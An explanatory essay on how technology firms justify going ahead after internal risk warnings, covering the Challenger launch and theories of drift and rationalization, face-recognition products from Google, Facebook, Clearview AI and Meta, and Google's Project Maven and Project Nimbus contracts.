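# How technology firms have justified going ahead after internal risk warnings

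## Warnings, justifications and rationalizations: the background

Technology firms employ safety engineers, privacy lawyers, user researchers and testers who attack a system before anyone hostile does, and they hire outside advisers, to find out what could go wrong with a product. Sometimes these people conclude that a product will hurt someone and should be delayed, changed or abandoned, and sometimes the firm goes ahead anyway. Documented cases come from face recognition, social media, self-driving cars and, more recently, the laboratories that build large AI models. The problem is older than these industries, and much of the theory about it comes from engineering disasters and criminology.

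An internal warning is a finding or objection about risk that came from a firm's staff or hired advisers and reached someone able to change the decision. A worry that an engineer shared only with a colleague doesn't count, even if it proved correct, because nobody with power had a chance to act on it.

A justification is the reason, good or bad, that a firm gives for going ahead. Every drug, bridge and aircraft carries some risk, so proceeding after a warning is not wrong in itself. A rationalization is a justification, possibly a true one, that protects a decision the firm has already made and would have kept even if the justification had proved false.

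Five justifications recur often enough to need names:

- The inevitability argument: abstaining is pointless, because someone else will build the thing anyway.
- The good-purpose argument: the product's benefits or mission outweigh or excuse its risks.
- The already-public argument: the product adds no harm, because the information it uses or gives is already available.
- The fix-later argument: problems are best found and repaired after release.
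- The unproven-harm argument: the evidence of harm is too weak to justify stopping.

Any of these can be a sound justification in one case and a rationalization in another, so the wording alone settles nothing.

### Telling a justification from a rationalization

Outsiders can't see directly whether a reason influenced a firm's decision, but three signs help. The first is when the reason was recorded. A reason in the minutes of the launch meeting is better evidence of how the firm decided than the same reason in a press statement issued after the story broke. It isn't conclusive, since people have reasons they never write down, and a careful lawyer can put reasons on record for show.

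Another sign is whether any evidence could have changed the reason. If a firm says "We launch unless the error rate exceeds one in a thousand", a test result could stop the launch. No evidence could do that when the firm says "The benefits outweigh the risks" but has no figure for either and has assigned nobody to find one.

Another sign is whether the firm applies its reason consistently, even when it supports the opposite decision. A firm that dismisses a study of harm because the sample was small should also dismiss a small study that flatters the product. A firm that cites a rival's plans as a reason to build should also treat a rival's restraint as a reason to hold back. Consistency is probably the hardest of the signs to fake, because a firm has to give something up to show it.

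Six questions put cases from very different industries on the same footing:

- Who gave the warning?
- What did they warn of?
- Who with the power to act heard it?
- What reason did the firm give at the time?
- What reason did it give later?
- What followed?

### The Challenger launch

The best-known theory in this field comes from a case involving a government agency and its contractor. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and its crew of seven died. The O-rings, rubber-like seals in the joints of the solid rocket boosters, had failed, and hot gas burned through.

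Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had objected the night before the launch, according to testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. The forecast for launch time was about 26 degrees Fahrenheit. The coldest rubber O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53 degrees, in January 1985, and more soot had leaked past the first seal on that flight than on any other. Rubber stiffens in the cold, and Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared sealing the joint with it to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. On a teleconference that began at 8:45 p.m., Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53 degrees.

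Two things weakened the engineers' case: a flight at 75 degrees had also leaked soot, and Boisjoly couldn't quantify his concern when asked. George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said the recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch over the contractor's objection. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project for NASA, complained that Thiokol was inventing a launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and that such a rule might keep the shuttle from flying until April. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued again for waiting. Then Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launch.

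In those hours, the burden of proof had shifted from those who wanted to launch to those who wanted to wait. At an ordinary flight review, the contractor had to show that the shuttle was ready. This time, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He said he had noticed the switch only several days later. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out at the hearing that the engineers could not have found such a proof. Five of the seals did not fail, so a proof that they all would fail would have been wrong. Brian Russell, then a program manager at Thiokol, still sees it that way. "It's impossible to prove that it's unsafe," he says in The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger*. The engineers had claimed only that the risk was going up significantly.

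When Thiokol's managers recommended launch, they conceded that the data on temperature were inconclusive. Under the usual rule, inconclusive data would have been a reason not to launch, so the consistency sign applies here.

The warning reached Lund, Mason, Hardy, Mulloy and Mulloy's boss, Stanley Reinartz, any of whom could probably have stopped the countdown. It went no further up the launch chain than Reinartz, who testified that he had decided not to take it higher. Mulloy considered the matter settled at his own level. Four more senior officials, including the launch director, told the commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objection, and the launch director testified that he would not have launched had he known. The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position, against the views of its own engineers, "in order to accommodate a major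 customer".

### Drift

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the accident as an example of organizational misconduct but came to reject that description. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) recounts that her view changed in the thirteenth month of her research, when she checked three of the most controversial rule violations the commission had reported and found that each action had followed NASA's rules. Mulloy, for instance, had infuriated members of the commission by waiving a formal constraint on the booster joints before six flights in a row. But a waiver at NASA was a signed document recording that engineers had done an extra review and that the rules permitted an exception. Feynman was astonished to find the phrase "acceptable risk" on the booster charts. Vaughan found it on the charts for other shuttle parts too, because NASA's safety procedure required it.

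Her explanation is the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a known fault as normal because nothing has yet gone badly wrong. When a shuttle came back with damaged O-rings, engineers treated the damage as a possible danger, analysed how much of it the joint could stand, and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. Once the next flight landed safely, that decision became a precedent for accepting somewhat worse damage. Managers and engineers did this together, and the engineers who opposed the January 1986 launch had drawn up the charts used to support the earlier approvals.

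Two conditions kept the cycle going. First, everyone at NASA took budget and schedule pressure for granted, so trading some safety margin against cost looked like ordinary engineering. Second, the organization lost information by dividing up the work, which Vaughan calls structural secrecy. Day-long arguments over thick packages of charts at the lowest level of review had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes by the time they reached the top.

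Vaughan's account is persuasive about the years before 1986, but less so about the night before the launch, when people plainly said to stop and managers overrode them. She argues that the same forces produced that decision, with the cold as one more anomaly to absorb. Boisjoly, who read her draft, objected: "You make us sound like puppets." Not all criminologists have accepted her account either. Michalowski and Kramer, in *State-Corporate Crime and Criminological Inquiry*, class Challenger as a crime that a state agency and a business committed jointly. But their definition depends on serious harm and joint action, so it could apply even if Vaughan is right about what the managers believed.

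Later events gave her account some support. In 1996 she predicted another accident, reasoning that new people in the same positions would face the same forces, and in 2003 NASA lost the shuttle Columbia. The official report on that accident echoed the findings on Challenger, according to Columbia Magazine. The investigating board had brought Vaughan in, so its agreement with her isn't fully independent.

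### Excuses and inattention

Vaughan's managers sincerely thought the launch was safe. Other theories start from people who have some sense that they are doing wrong.

In 1957, the criminologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza observed that many juvenile delinquents accepted ordinary morality and felt guilt. They argued that these delinquents could break rules they believed in by using excuses, which they called techniques of neutralization: "I couldn't help it", "nobody got hurt", "they had it coming", "my accusers are worse" and "I did it for my friends". Sykes and Matza held that these excuses often come before the act and make it possible. So even if a firm wrote down its reason before making a decision, that reason may still be an excuse.

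The psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement covers similar ground and suits large organizations better. Bandura argued that people normally hold themselves to their own standards but can selectively switch off that self-control. They cite a worthy end, compare their conduct with something worse, play down the consequences, or blame or dehumanize the victims. They may also describe harmful acts in bland terms or spread responsibility so widely that nobody feels responsible. Both are easy in a large firm, where public relations staff can supply the wording and many departments can share the responsibility.

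However, the wording of a warning is an unreliable guide to how worried its writer was. Vaughan found that "catastrophe" was a routine label at NASA that applied to more than 700 shuttle parts, so a memo that used the word didn't alarm anyone. Engineers who were really frightened talked about having "a bad day".

In 2004, Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick described a subtler process, which they called ethical fading. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, summarizes it as moral considerations slipping out of attention as people concentrate on efficiency, growth or competition. Such people need no excuse, because they don't see a moral question. Mason's remark about the two hats may be an instance, since he was asking Lund to look at the same data as a different kind of problem.

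### Calculation

The popular explanation is that managers know the danger and trade it for gain. Scholars call this the amoral calculator model. Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, describes it as the view that managers under competitive pressure break the law unless the penalty they expect exceeds what they stand to gain. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) contains a looser version of the idea. It lists "corporate indifference", meaning that companies accept known risks when profits are at stake, among the things that make AI risks worse.

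Real cases support the model. Executives in the American heavy electrical equipment industry admitted they had known their price-fixing was illegal and harmful. In the case of the Ford Pinto, which had a vulnerable fuel tank, documents surfaced that compared the cost of a redesign with the value of the lives it would save. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz disputed this example in 1991, arguing that Ford had written the notorious Pinto memo about cars in general, for a federal regulator, and had not used it to design the Pinto.

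Vaughan complains that researchers have often assumed the model and seldom tested it. When they did test it, they found little support. Peter Grabosky examined 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies and found careful weighing of costs and benefits in two. Public bodies have no profits to protect, so the figure may understate how often firms calculate, but it is still weak support for a theory that many people treat as obvious.

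### What would tell the accounts apart

The accounts predict different paper trails. If managers calculated, there should be documents from before the decision that state the harm and weigh it against money or time, and probably signs of an effort to keep those documents from regulators. Behaviour should also change when penalties rise. Drift should leave a long series of approvals, each a little more permissive than the last, filed openly and within the rules, some of them signed by people who later objected. If people excused themselves, they should have acknowledged the harm in the files and then explained why it doesn't count or is someone else's responsibility. Ethical fading is the hardest to detect, because the files would cover schedule and market share but never mention who might get hurt.

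One organization can show several of these at once. The silence of NASA's middle managers toward their superiors can be read as concealment or as a normal division of labour, and the documents from that night are consistent with both readings.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for AI laboratories that does not require knowing what anyone was thinking. The paper extends Vaughan's theory from Challenger, Three Mile Island and Boeing's partly self-certified 737 MAX to the firms that build frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. The test is based on when these firms revise their published safety policies. Revisions should follow new safety findings if a firm is learning, and competitive events, such as a rival's release, if it is drifting. The test is good in principle,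 though a rival's release and a new safety finding can easily come in the same month. Barkett and colleagues do not run it, and they concede that the present evidence is consistent with either learning or drift.

### What the record leaves out

Nearly everything the public knows about internal warnings comes from leaks, lawsuits and official inquiries, which usually follow harm or at least a dispute. Warnings usually stay private if the firm heeded them, or if it ignored them and they turned out to be mistaken. For example, the Thiokol engineers who lost the argument in January 1986 had earlier brought about a two-month launch delay, which did not lead to a presidential commission.

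Suppose one firm receives a hundred serious warnings, acts on ninety-nine, and ignores one that proves right. Another firm ignores all hundred, and one proves right. Each has one scandal, so the two firms look the same from outside. Scandals alone therefore can't show what share of warnings firms ignore, or what share of ignored warnings were wrong. Estimating those shares would require the full list of warnings from a sample of firms that were not chosen for their disasters. Such research is rare, but Eugene Soltes came close for misconduct generally. *Battle for Our Souls* (2022), a legal paper on corporate liability, notes that he found frequent violations inside three "average" public companies. His finding suggests that the public cases are a small part of the total, but it doesn't show whether they are typical.

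Evidence is also selected within a single case. Fifteen working engineers took part in the Challenger teleconference, but the commission called only the seven who had opposed the launch. Its report said a 1977 memo had called the booster design "unacceptable". Vaughan found the original memo, which called "no change" to the design unacceptable and then listed ways to fix it. The commission's investigators were diligent and could demand every document, though they had a three-month deadline. A plaintiff's lawyer or a leaker has less access and more reason to choose the most damaging documents, while a company defending itself will choose those that help its case.

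## Identifying strangers by face: Google, Facebook, Clearview AI and Meta's glasses

Most decisions to hold a product back stay private, but Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, announced one at a technology conference in May 2011. He said that Google had built software that could name a stranger from a photograph and had decided not to release it. As far as he knew, it was the only technology Google had built and then, after looking at it, decided to stop. By 2019 a start-up, Clearview AI, was selling software that could do this to American police. In 2026 journalists found the parts of a face-recognition system in an app that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had put on millions of phones.

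### How a face search works

Face search software turns each face into a template, or faceprint, which is a list of numbers. Comparing these lists works better than comparing photographs pixel by pixel, because a turned head or different lighting changes nearly every pixel. One program finds the face in the picture, and another crops and straightens it. A neural network, a program that has learned from examples, then converts the cropped image into the list. FaceNet, a system that Google researchers published in 2015, used 128 numbers per face, none of which measures a single feature such as the width of the nose. The researchers showed the network photographs in threes, two of one person and one of somebody else, and adjusted it until the lists for the same person were closer together than the lists for different people.

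The distance between two lists *a* and *b* is √Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)², the straight-line distance in 128 dimensions. If it falls below a threshold the operator has chosen, the software reports a possible match. A search compares the template of a new photograph with every template in the database and shows the closest ones.

Searching a larger database produces more false matches. If the software wrongly matches two different people with probability *p*, a search through *N* templates produces about *p* × *N* false matches. If *p* is one in a million, a file of 100,000 mugshots gives a false match in one search out of ten, while a database of 30 billion photographs gives 30,000 per search. The operator can tighten the threshold until *p* is one in a trillion, which reduces the 30,000 to 0.03, but the software will then miss more genuine matches, especially in blurred pictures. This arithmetic is crude,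 because the same people appear in many photographs and relatives look alike, but a database of billions will still contain very good lookalikes of almost anyone.

A mugshot file also covers only people the police have already arrested. Kashmir Hill, the New York Times reporter who exposed Clearview, told Hendrix (2023), in *Your Face Belongs to Us*, that the company gave police "a database that had everybody in it". It included children, foreigners and people who had never dealt with the police. Better software reduces false matches but increases the danger to people who need to stay anonymous, such as a demonstrator or a woman hiding from a violent former husband.

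### Google and Facebook hold back

Schmidt described the worry as his own, and said he was troubled by face recognition combined with the tracking of mobile phones. Google continued to use face recognition in a limited way. Its photo service, launched in 2015, groups the faces in a user's own albums.

Facebook was better placed than anyone to build a face search, because its users had spent years uploading photographs and labelling their friends in them. By 2014 its researchers had a system, DeepFace, that could tell whether two photographs showed the same person with 97.35% accuracy on a standard test, about as well as people can. Hill reported in 2023 that a Facebook engineer wore a smartphone strapped to the brim of his baseball cap at a meeting in early 2017. When he looked at a colleague, the phone spoke the colleague's name. Facebook never released the device, but it did suggest names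 for friends in uploaded photographs until 2021, when it shut that system down and said it would delete more than a billion faceprints.

Conscience may not fully explain the restraint. Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act lets people sue a company for taking their faceprints without consent, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle a claim over its photo labels, a far milder product than a search engine for strangers. A large firm with known users and plenty of money had good financial reasons to stop. The restraint still had an effect for some time. FindFace, a Russian app that could identify strangers from their profiles on one social network, appeared only in 2016, five years after Schmidt's announcement.

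### Clearview's reasons

In 2017, Hoan Ton-That and Richard Schwartz started the company that became Clearview. Ton-That was an Australian programmer who had made Facebook quizzes and iPhone games, and Schwartz was a former aide to the New York mayor Rudolph Giuliani. Their software copied photographs from social networks and other websites without asking the sites or the people pictured. When Hill wrote about Clearview in January 2020, the company claimed to have three billion photographs. By 2023 the number was 30 billion.

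Clearview is a poor example of a company going ahead after internal warnings, because the best-known objections came from outside. In early 2020, Twitter, Google and Facebook told it to stop taking pictures from their sites. At least in public, the company's hired advisers supported it. In 2019 Paul Clement, a former US solicitor general, wrote a memorandum assuring police departments that they could lawfully use the product.

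The founders' main justification was that the photographs were already public. Ton-That compared Clearview with Google, which also copies public web pages and makes them searchable, and the company advertised itself to police as a Google for faces. Its lawyers built on the comparison, arguing that the First Amendment protects a right to collect public information and pass it on. They included Floyd Abrams, who had represented the New York Times in the Pentagon Papers case.

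Clearview's other justification was that its tool catches criminals, especially people who sexually abuse children. Hill told Hendrix that the founders first offered the app to hotels and property companies and let billionaires try it. They reached the police by chance, when a security executive who was vetting the app for a New York landlord, and who had been a police officer, said his former colleagues would like it. So catching abusers can't have been why they built it, though it could still be a good reason to keep selling it to police if the results were good enough.

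### Arrests, right and wrong

Some uses of Clearview had very good results. In 2019 American investigators could not identify a man pictured abusing a young girl. A Clearview search found his face in the background of someone else's Instagram photograph, taken at a trade fair in Las Vegas. Investigators traced him through the company whose stand he was at, and a court sentenced him to 35 years in prison. Clearview also helped Andrew Conlyn, a Florida man charged with vehicular homicide, who said he had been the passenger in the car. His lawyers used the tool to identify a passer-by who had pulled him from the passenger side, and prosecutors dropped the case.

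The Las Vegas photograph complicates Clearview's main argument. It was already public, but nobody could have found the man in it by searching for a name. Clearview made the picture useful to the police by connecting it to his face, and it does the same with pictures of people who have done nothing wrong.

Police can also mishandle a match. In November 2022 officers in Georgia arrested Randal Reid on warrants from Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. A sheriff's office there had used Clearview on video of a thief buying handbags with a stolen card, but cited only a "credible source" when it applied for a warrant. Reid spent six days in jail. By January 2025 the Washington Post had counted at least eight Americans whom police had wrongly arrested after a face-recognition match. Clearview didn't supply most of those matches. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a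 different product matched his old driving-licence photograph to a shoplifter. These arrests are therefore better evidence about careless police work than about scraped photographs, although a larger database does contain more people whom police could mistake for a suspect.

Nobody knows how many good results there have been compared with bad ones. Clearview gave officers free trials, often requiring only an email address, and Hill found that no one was checking whether the app worked on their kind of footage. Officers could use a match without telling anyone how a person had become a suspect. Clearview submitted its algorithm to the US government's standards institute for testing only years later. The algorithm did well, but such a test measures the software, not what an officer does with a match. Clearview could see more of what its customers were doing than the public could. When officers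 ran Hill's photograph at her request, company representatives phoned them to ask if they were talking to the press.

### How regulators and courts answered

In February 2021, four Canadian privacy commissioners rejected Clearview's argument that it needed no consent to use publicly available information. They said Canadian law defines that phrase narrowly, to cover things like telephone directories and published books but not social media pages. They called the database mass surveillance and held that no reasonable person would think its purpose appropriate. Three provinces then ordered the company to stop collecting their residents' pictures and to delete those it had.

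Clearview went to court and won part of the argument. A judge in British Columbia upheld that province's order in December 2024. In May 2025 an Alberta judge also found the company's purpose unreasonable, but Ton-That's comparison with Google persuaded him that the law was too broad. He ruled that its narrow definition of public information violated freedom of expression because the law would also apply to ordinary search engines.

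European regulators were harsher. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, France added €5.2 million because the company ignored its order, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. European law gives faceprints special protection, and posting a photo online doesn't count as consent for a company to make one. Hill told Hendrix that, as of September 2023, Clearview had paid none of the fines imposed by then. The regulators had forced the company out of their countries, but their citizens were still in its database.

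Britain's data regulator fined Clearview about £7.5 million in May 2022, and the two sides have been in court since over whether British law applies to the company. A tribunal cancelled the fine in October 2023 because Clearview's customers were foreign police and government bodies. A higher tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025, and Clearview took the case to the Court of Appeal, which heard it from 19 to 21 October 2026. The campaign group Privacy International argued that serving foreign police gives no exemption (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). Monitoring people's behaviour is one way a foreign firm can come under British law, but Clearview told the court that its technology doesn't do this. It also said that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).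 If Clearview can't remove British faces, it would also struggle to remove anyone else who objects.

In the United States, judges in Illinois, Vermont and California declined to dismiss cases against Clearview on First Amendment grounds, though they were deciding only whether the cases could go ahead. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) settled its Illinois suit in May 2022. Clearview agreed not to sell its database to private companies or individuals, with narrow exceptions, and not to provide it to Illinois police for five years. It could no longer sell to hotels and landlords, the market its founders had started with, but it could still sell to police in most of the country.

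A separate class action sought money from Clearview. The company had little, so the lawyers negotiated a 23% stake in it for the people whose faces it had taken, and a judge approved the deal in March 2025. A federal appeals court threw out the deal in July 2026, holding that a representative of people outside Illinois should have agreed before the judge approved such "meager" benefits, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*. The appeals judges also thought the lawyers had shaped the deal largely to keep a chance of a large payout, according to Bilyk (2026) in *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed*.

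### Meta's NameTag

Meta considered adding face recognition to the first version of its Ray-Ban camera glasses in 2021 but dropped the idea over technical problems and ethical concerns. In February 2026, a New York Times investigation, reprinted in the Oman Observer as *Meta to add facial recognition technology to its smart glasses* (2026), reported that Meta planned to add it after all, perhaps within the year. The feature, which Meta called NameTag internally, would identify people the wearer was looking at and provide information about them through an AI assistant.

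Meta's staff had been discussing since early 2025 how to release facial recognition on its glasses, and they knew the objections. An internal document from May 2025 said the feature carried "safety and privacy risks" and proposed releasing it first to people at a conference for the blind, then to everyone. It also described a "dynamic political environment" as a good time to launch, because "many civil society groups that we would expect to attack us" would be busy with other things.

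The memo doesn't prove that Meta thought its critics were right, since a firm that believed in its product might also prefer to launch while its opponents were occupied. But Meta publicly promised a "thoughtful approach" in February, and its staff had been planning to launch when fewer people would be free to examine the product.

Meta was also weakening its own checks. Under a 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, it had to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product. In January 2025 it limited how long reviews could take and gave its privacy teams less influence over releases. Staff who worked on these reviews asked whether Meta would still comply with the settlement. Andie Millan, a director of risk review in the division that makes the glasses, told them that the changes would "push the bounds" of the settlement and that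 "Mark wants to push on it a little bit", meaning Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. The staff's question counts fully as an internal warning because a director responsible for the process heard and answered it, though it concerned the review process and not NameTag in particular.

Zuckerberg's reasons were commercial, according to three people involved. He wanted face recognition to set the glasses apart from coming rivals and make the assistant more useful. It would also benefit blind people. Meta had worked on face recognition for them for years, and the head of Be My Eyes, which makes an app for blind people, had been talking to Meta about such glasses for a year. But helping blind people would justify only a product for them, and Meta planned to sell the feature to everyone.

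Three senators wrote to Zuckerberg on 17 March to demand details. They accepted that face recognition could help blind users but argued that Meta's privacy record raised serious questions, according to Senator Markey's office (2026). In April more than 70 advocacy groups asked Meta to scrap the feature, warning that stalkers could use it to identify strangers silently. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), one of the groups, gives that number in its notice *WIRED* (2026).

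Much of the system was already on people's phones. On 4 June, WIRED's investigation *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* showed that Meta had been adding NameTag code since January to the app that controls the glasses. People had downloaded the app more than 50 million times. Meta had not switched the feature on, but three AI models were in place to find faces, crop them and turn them into faceprints. The code would compare each face with a database on the phone, which Meta had configured to receive updates from its servers. It would also crop the faces it failed to recognize and save them in a folder marked "pending". Two outside researchers reproduced WIRED's main findings.

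Meta's spokesman Ryan Daniels replied that the code was "merely evidence" of exploration, that "nothing has shipped to consumers" and that Meta was "not building a central face database" (Horne, 2026, *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*). Software companies often ship unfinished code that they later abandon, so he may have been right that no one had made a final decision. Andy Stone, the head of communications, went further and said Meta couldn't explain how the system would work because "the feature does not exist". That was true only in the sense that users could not turn the feature on. Meta would not tell WIRED whether it had already created face profiles or how long the app would keep the faces of people it didn't recognize.

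The day after the report, Meta released a new version of the app with nearly all of the code removed. Cooper Quintin, who had helped check WIRED's findings, and Rindala Alajaji credited public pressure in *VICTORY* (2026), a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Meta denied that the timing was connected to the report, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*. A coincidence is possible but hard to believe. Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026) reported that Stone now described the feature as purely exploratory.

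A month later Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, who had called WIRED's report "incredibly misleading", confirmed that Meta was considering the feature. He gave his reasons in an interview covered in Social Media Today's *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses* (2026). He said that blind people ask above all to know who is in the room, that veterans with brain injuries want help remembering whom they are talking to, and that other people forget names, which Meta calls "the cocktail party problem". The glasses he described would recognize only people the wearer had met and had asked the glasses to remember, using encrypted data on the wearer's device.

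Such a product would be far less dangerous than Clearview's, because it couldn't name a stranger on a train. It is also narrower than what Meta had discussed. The Times's sources said the options had included identifying strangers with public Instagram accounts. Meta may have scaled back its plans after the outcry, or it may never have seriously considered the wider version. Limiting whom the glasses name doesn't determine what happens to the faces in the "pending" folder, which belong to people who haven't consented.

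Also in July, Meta added a privacy safeguard to its glasses while reportedly testing a "super-sensing" prototype, according to *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Such glasses would run their cameras and sensors continually to keep a record of the wearer's day. One person involved told the Times that Zuckerberg had asked whether the small light that warns bystanders had to stay on.

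On 29 October Senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey wrote to Meta again. In the letter, quoted in Slashdot's *Two US Senators Raise Privacy Concerns About Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'* (2026), they alleged that Meta had identified risks to bystanders and vulnerable people before it launched the first glasses in 2021. They asked what safety testing Meta had done before the launch and gave it until 25 November to reply (Mangalam, 2026, *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks*).

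## Google's military and government contracts, 2017 to 2026

Google held back face search in 2011, before anyone outside the company could object. In 2018 it gave up a Pentagon contract because thousands of its employees objected, and it published rules against building weapons. In 2021 it signed a contract with the Israeli government after its lawyers, policy staff and hired consultants had warned that it could not see or control what the customer did. By 2026 Google had dropped its rules against building weapons and was supplying AI to the American military for classified work.

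### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to use AI to pick out objects and people in video from the military's drones, which numbered about 1,100, partly to help it aim strikes against the Islamic State. Google won an 18-month contract that September and tried to hide its role by working through a Virginia contractor, as The Intercept (2018) reported. Executives played the contract down as worth only $9 million, but the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year.

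Journalists revealed Google's part in Project Maven in March 2018. By early April, more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology", according to The Washington Times (2018). The number of signatures later reached about 4,000, and roughly a dozen people resigned. Some engineers refused to build a security tool, and their refusal could have made it harder for Google to bid for sensitive federal work. Current and former employees told Bloomberg (2018) that this boycott had set off the wider protest.

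The letter was an internal warning because it reached the chief executive. Its signatories objected to the purpose of the work and predicted that it would do lasting damage to Google's image, but they had no test results to report. Managers also worried about Google's image. Fortune (2018) reported that Fei-Fei Li, then chief scientist for AI in Google's cloud business, wrote in an email that she didn't know what would happen if the media took up the theme that Google was secretly building AI weapons.

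On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, told her staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ran out in March 2019. Her reason was that the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to the Gizmodo report quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). In giving this reason, she did not address whether the protesters were right, and Google did not promise to turn down other military AI work.

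The following week Google published its AI Principles, which listed "applications we will not pursue", including weapons and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. It also said it would consider whether it was building a custom product or providing general-purpose tools. That distinction mattered later, because a company that rents the same software to every customer can say it has not designed a weapon, even if one customer uses the software to choose targets.

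Google dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon contract later in 2018. Turner, a former research scientist at Google's AI laboratory, credits the principles for that in the memoir *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026).

### What the advisers said about Project Nimbus

Project Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract for Google and Amazon to supply the Israeli government and military with cloud computing. Google's share includes AI tools that detect objects in images and video. Most of what the public knows about Google's deliberations comes from internal documents described in The New York Times' *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations* (December 2024) and The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn't Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025).

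In January 2021, about three months before Google won the contract, its lawyers, policy staff and outside consultants told executives that its services might help someone violate human rights, including in the West Bank. They said Google would struggle to prevent this because it would have "very limited visibility" into how the customer used its software. Google would also be unable to restrict what information the Ministry of Defense or the Israeli Security Agency moved to the cloud, and those agencies could use the services for anything legal under the law that applied to them.

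The consultants came from Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a human rights consultancy. Google took little of the advice, or could not get Israel to agree to it:

| Advice before signature | What happened |
|---|---|
| Withhold AI and machine-learning tools from the military and other sensitive customers | Google had done this in other countries but did not do it in Israel |
| Write the AI Principles into the contract, ruling out weapons, surveillance and harm to people | The Israeli government did not add them |
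| Check that customers use the services as intended | The contract gave Google little means of checking |
| Obtain further assurances against human rights abuses | Israel accepted that Google could suspend customers who broke its terms of service or its acceptable use policy |

Google's right to suspend customers may have little force here. A second internal report, written after Google won the contract, noted that any conflict between Google's terms and Israel's requirements would be resolved in Israel's favour, and that Israel could extend the contract to as long as 23 years, "with limited ability for Google to walk away". When reporters asked whether Google could ever cut off service, a lawyer at the Israeli finance ministry said the tender did not allow it.

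The contract also required Google to resist foreign requests for Israeli data, and the company's staff thought this might put it in breach of international legal orders. Google and Amazon agreed to use coded payments to alert Israel to disclosures to foreign courts, according to leaked documents summarized by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

Unlike the warning about Challenger's O-rings, this one reached senior management. According to the first report, Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, would personally approve the bid with full understanding of the risks. The documents are more specific about what Google stood to gain than about the danger to Palestinians. They forecast that the deal would bring in $1.26 billion over seven years, a small sum for a company with sales of $258 billion in 2021. But Google's cloud business was well behind Amazon's and Microsoft's, and the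 deal gave it credibility with military customers.

### Google's public account

Google has said publicly that Nimbus is for Israeli ministries using its ordinary commercial cloud under its terms of service, and that it is "not directed at highly sensitive, classified or military workloads" connected with weapons or intelligence. Parts of this may be literally accurate because, according to the documents, Nimbus would carry only unclassified work for the defence ministry and the security agency, and a separate contract would cover classified work.

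Still, the statement is misleading about the customer. Google expected $525 million from the Ministry of Defense, compared with $208 million from the rest of the central government. The Intercept (2024) found that the deal was governed by "adjusted" terms that Google and Israel had drafted together, not by the general terms. Google also expected very limited visibility into its customers' work, so it was poorly placed to assure the public that none of that work was related to weapons.

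These documents show that Google foresaw that Israeli forces might use its tools to violate people's rights, and that it signed without the protections its advisers had recommended. None of them shows that Israeli forces did use the tools this way.

### Dismissals and new principles

The war in Gaza that began in October 2023 intensified the dispute inside Google. In April 2024 employees staged sit-ins at two Google offices over Nimbus. Police arrested nine of them, and Google fired about 50 people for taking part in protests. In October 2024 the company banned unauthorized signs and whiteboard messages.

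In February 2025 Google removed its list of AI applications it would not pursue. *Responsible AI*, a post co-written by Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, justified the change by saying that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that governments and standards bodies had since published common frameworks for it. The post also said that democracies should win the global competition for leadership in AI, so companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. Google replaced the list with a promise to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether benefits "substantially outweigh" risks.

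The 2018 principles had also included that weighing of benefits and risks. Google deleted the part that applied no matter how large the benefits seemed. Turner argues that a principle is something a company commits to in advance so that it can't talk itself out of it later, and that nobody can violate a promise to decide when the time comes. Google's change has some justification for weapons, since a flat ban would also rule out a system that shoots down incoming missiles. That reasoning doesn't extend to surveillance, because a company that wants democracies to prevail has no obvious need to drop a promise not to help with surveillance that breaks international norms.

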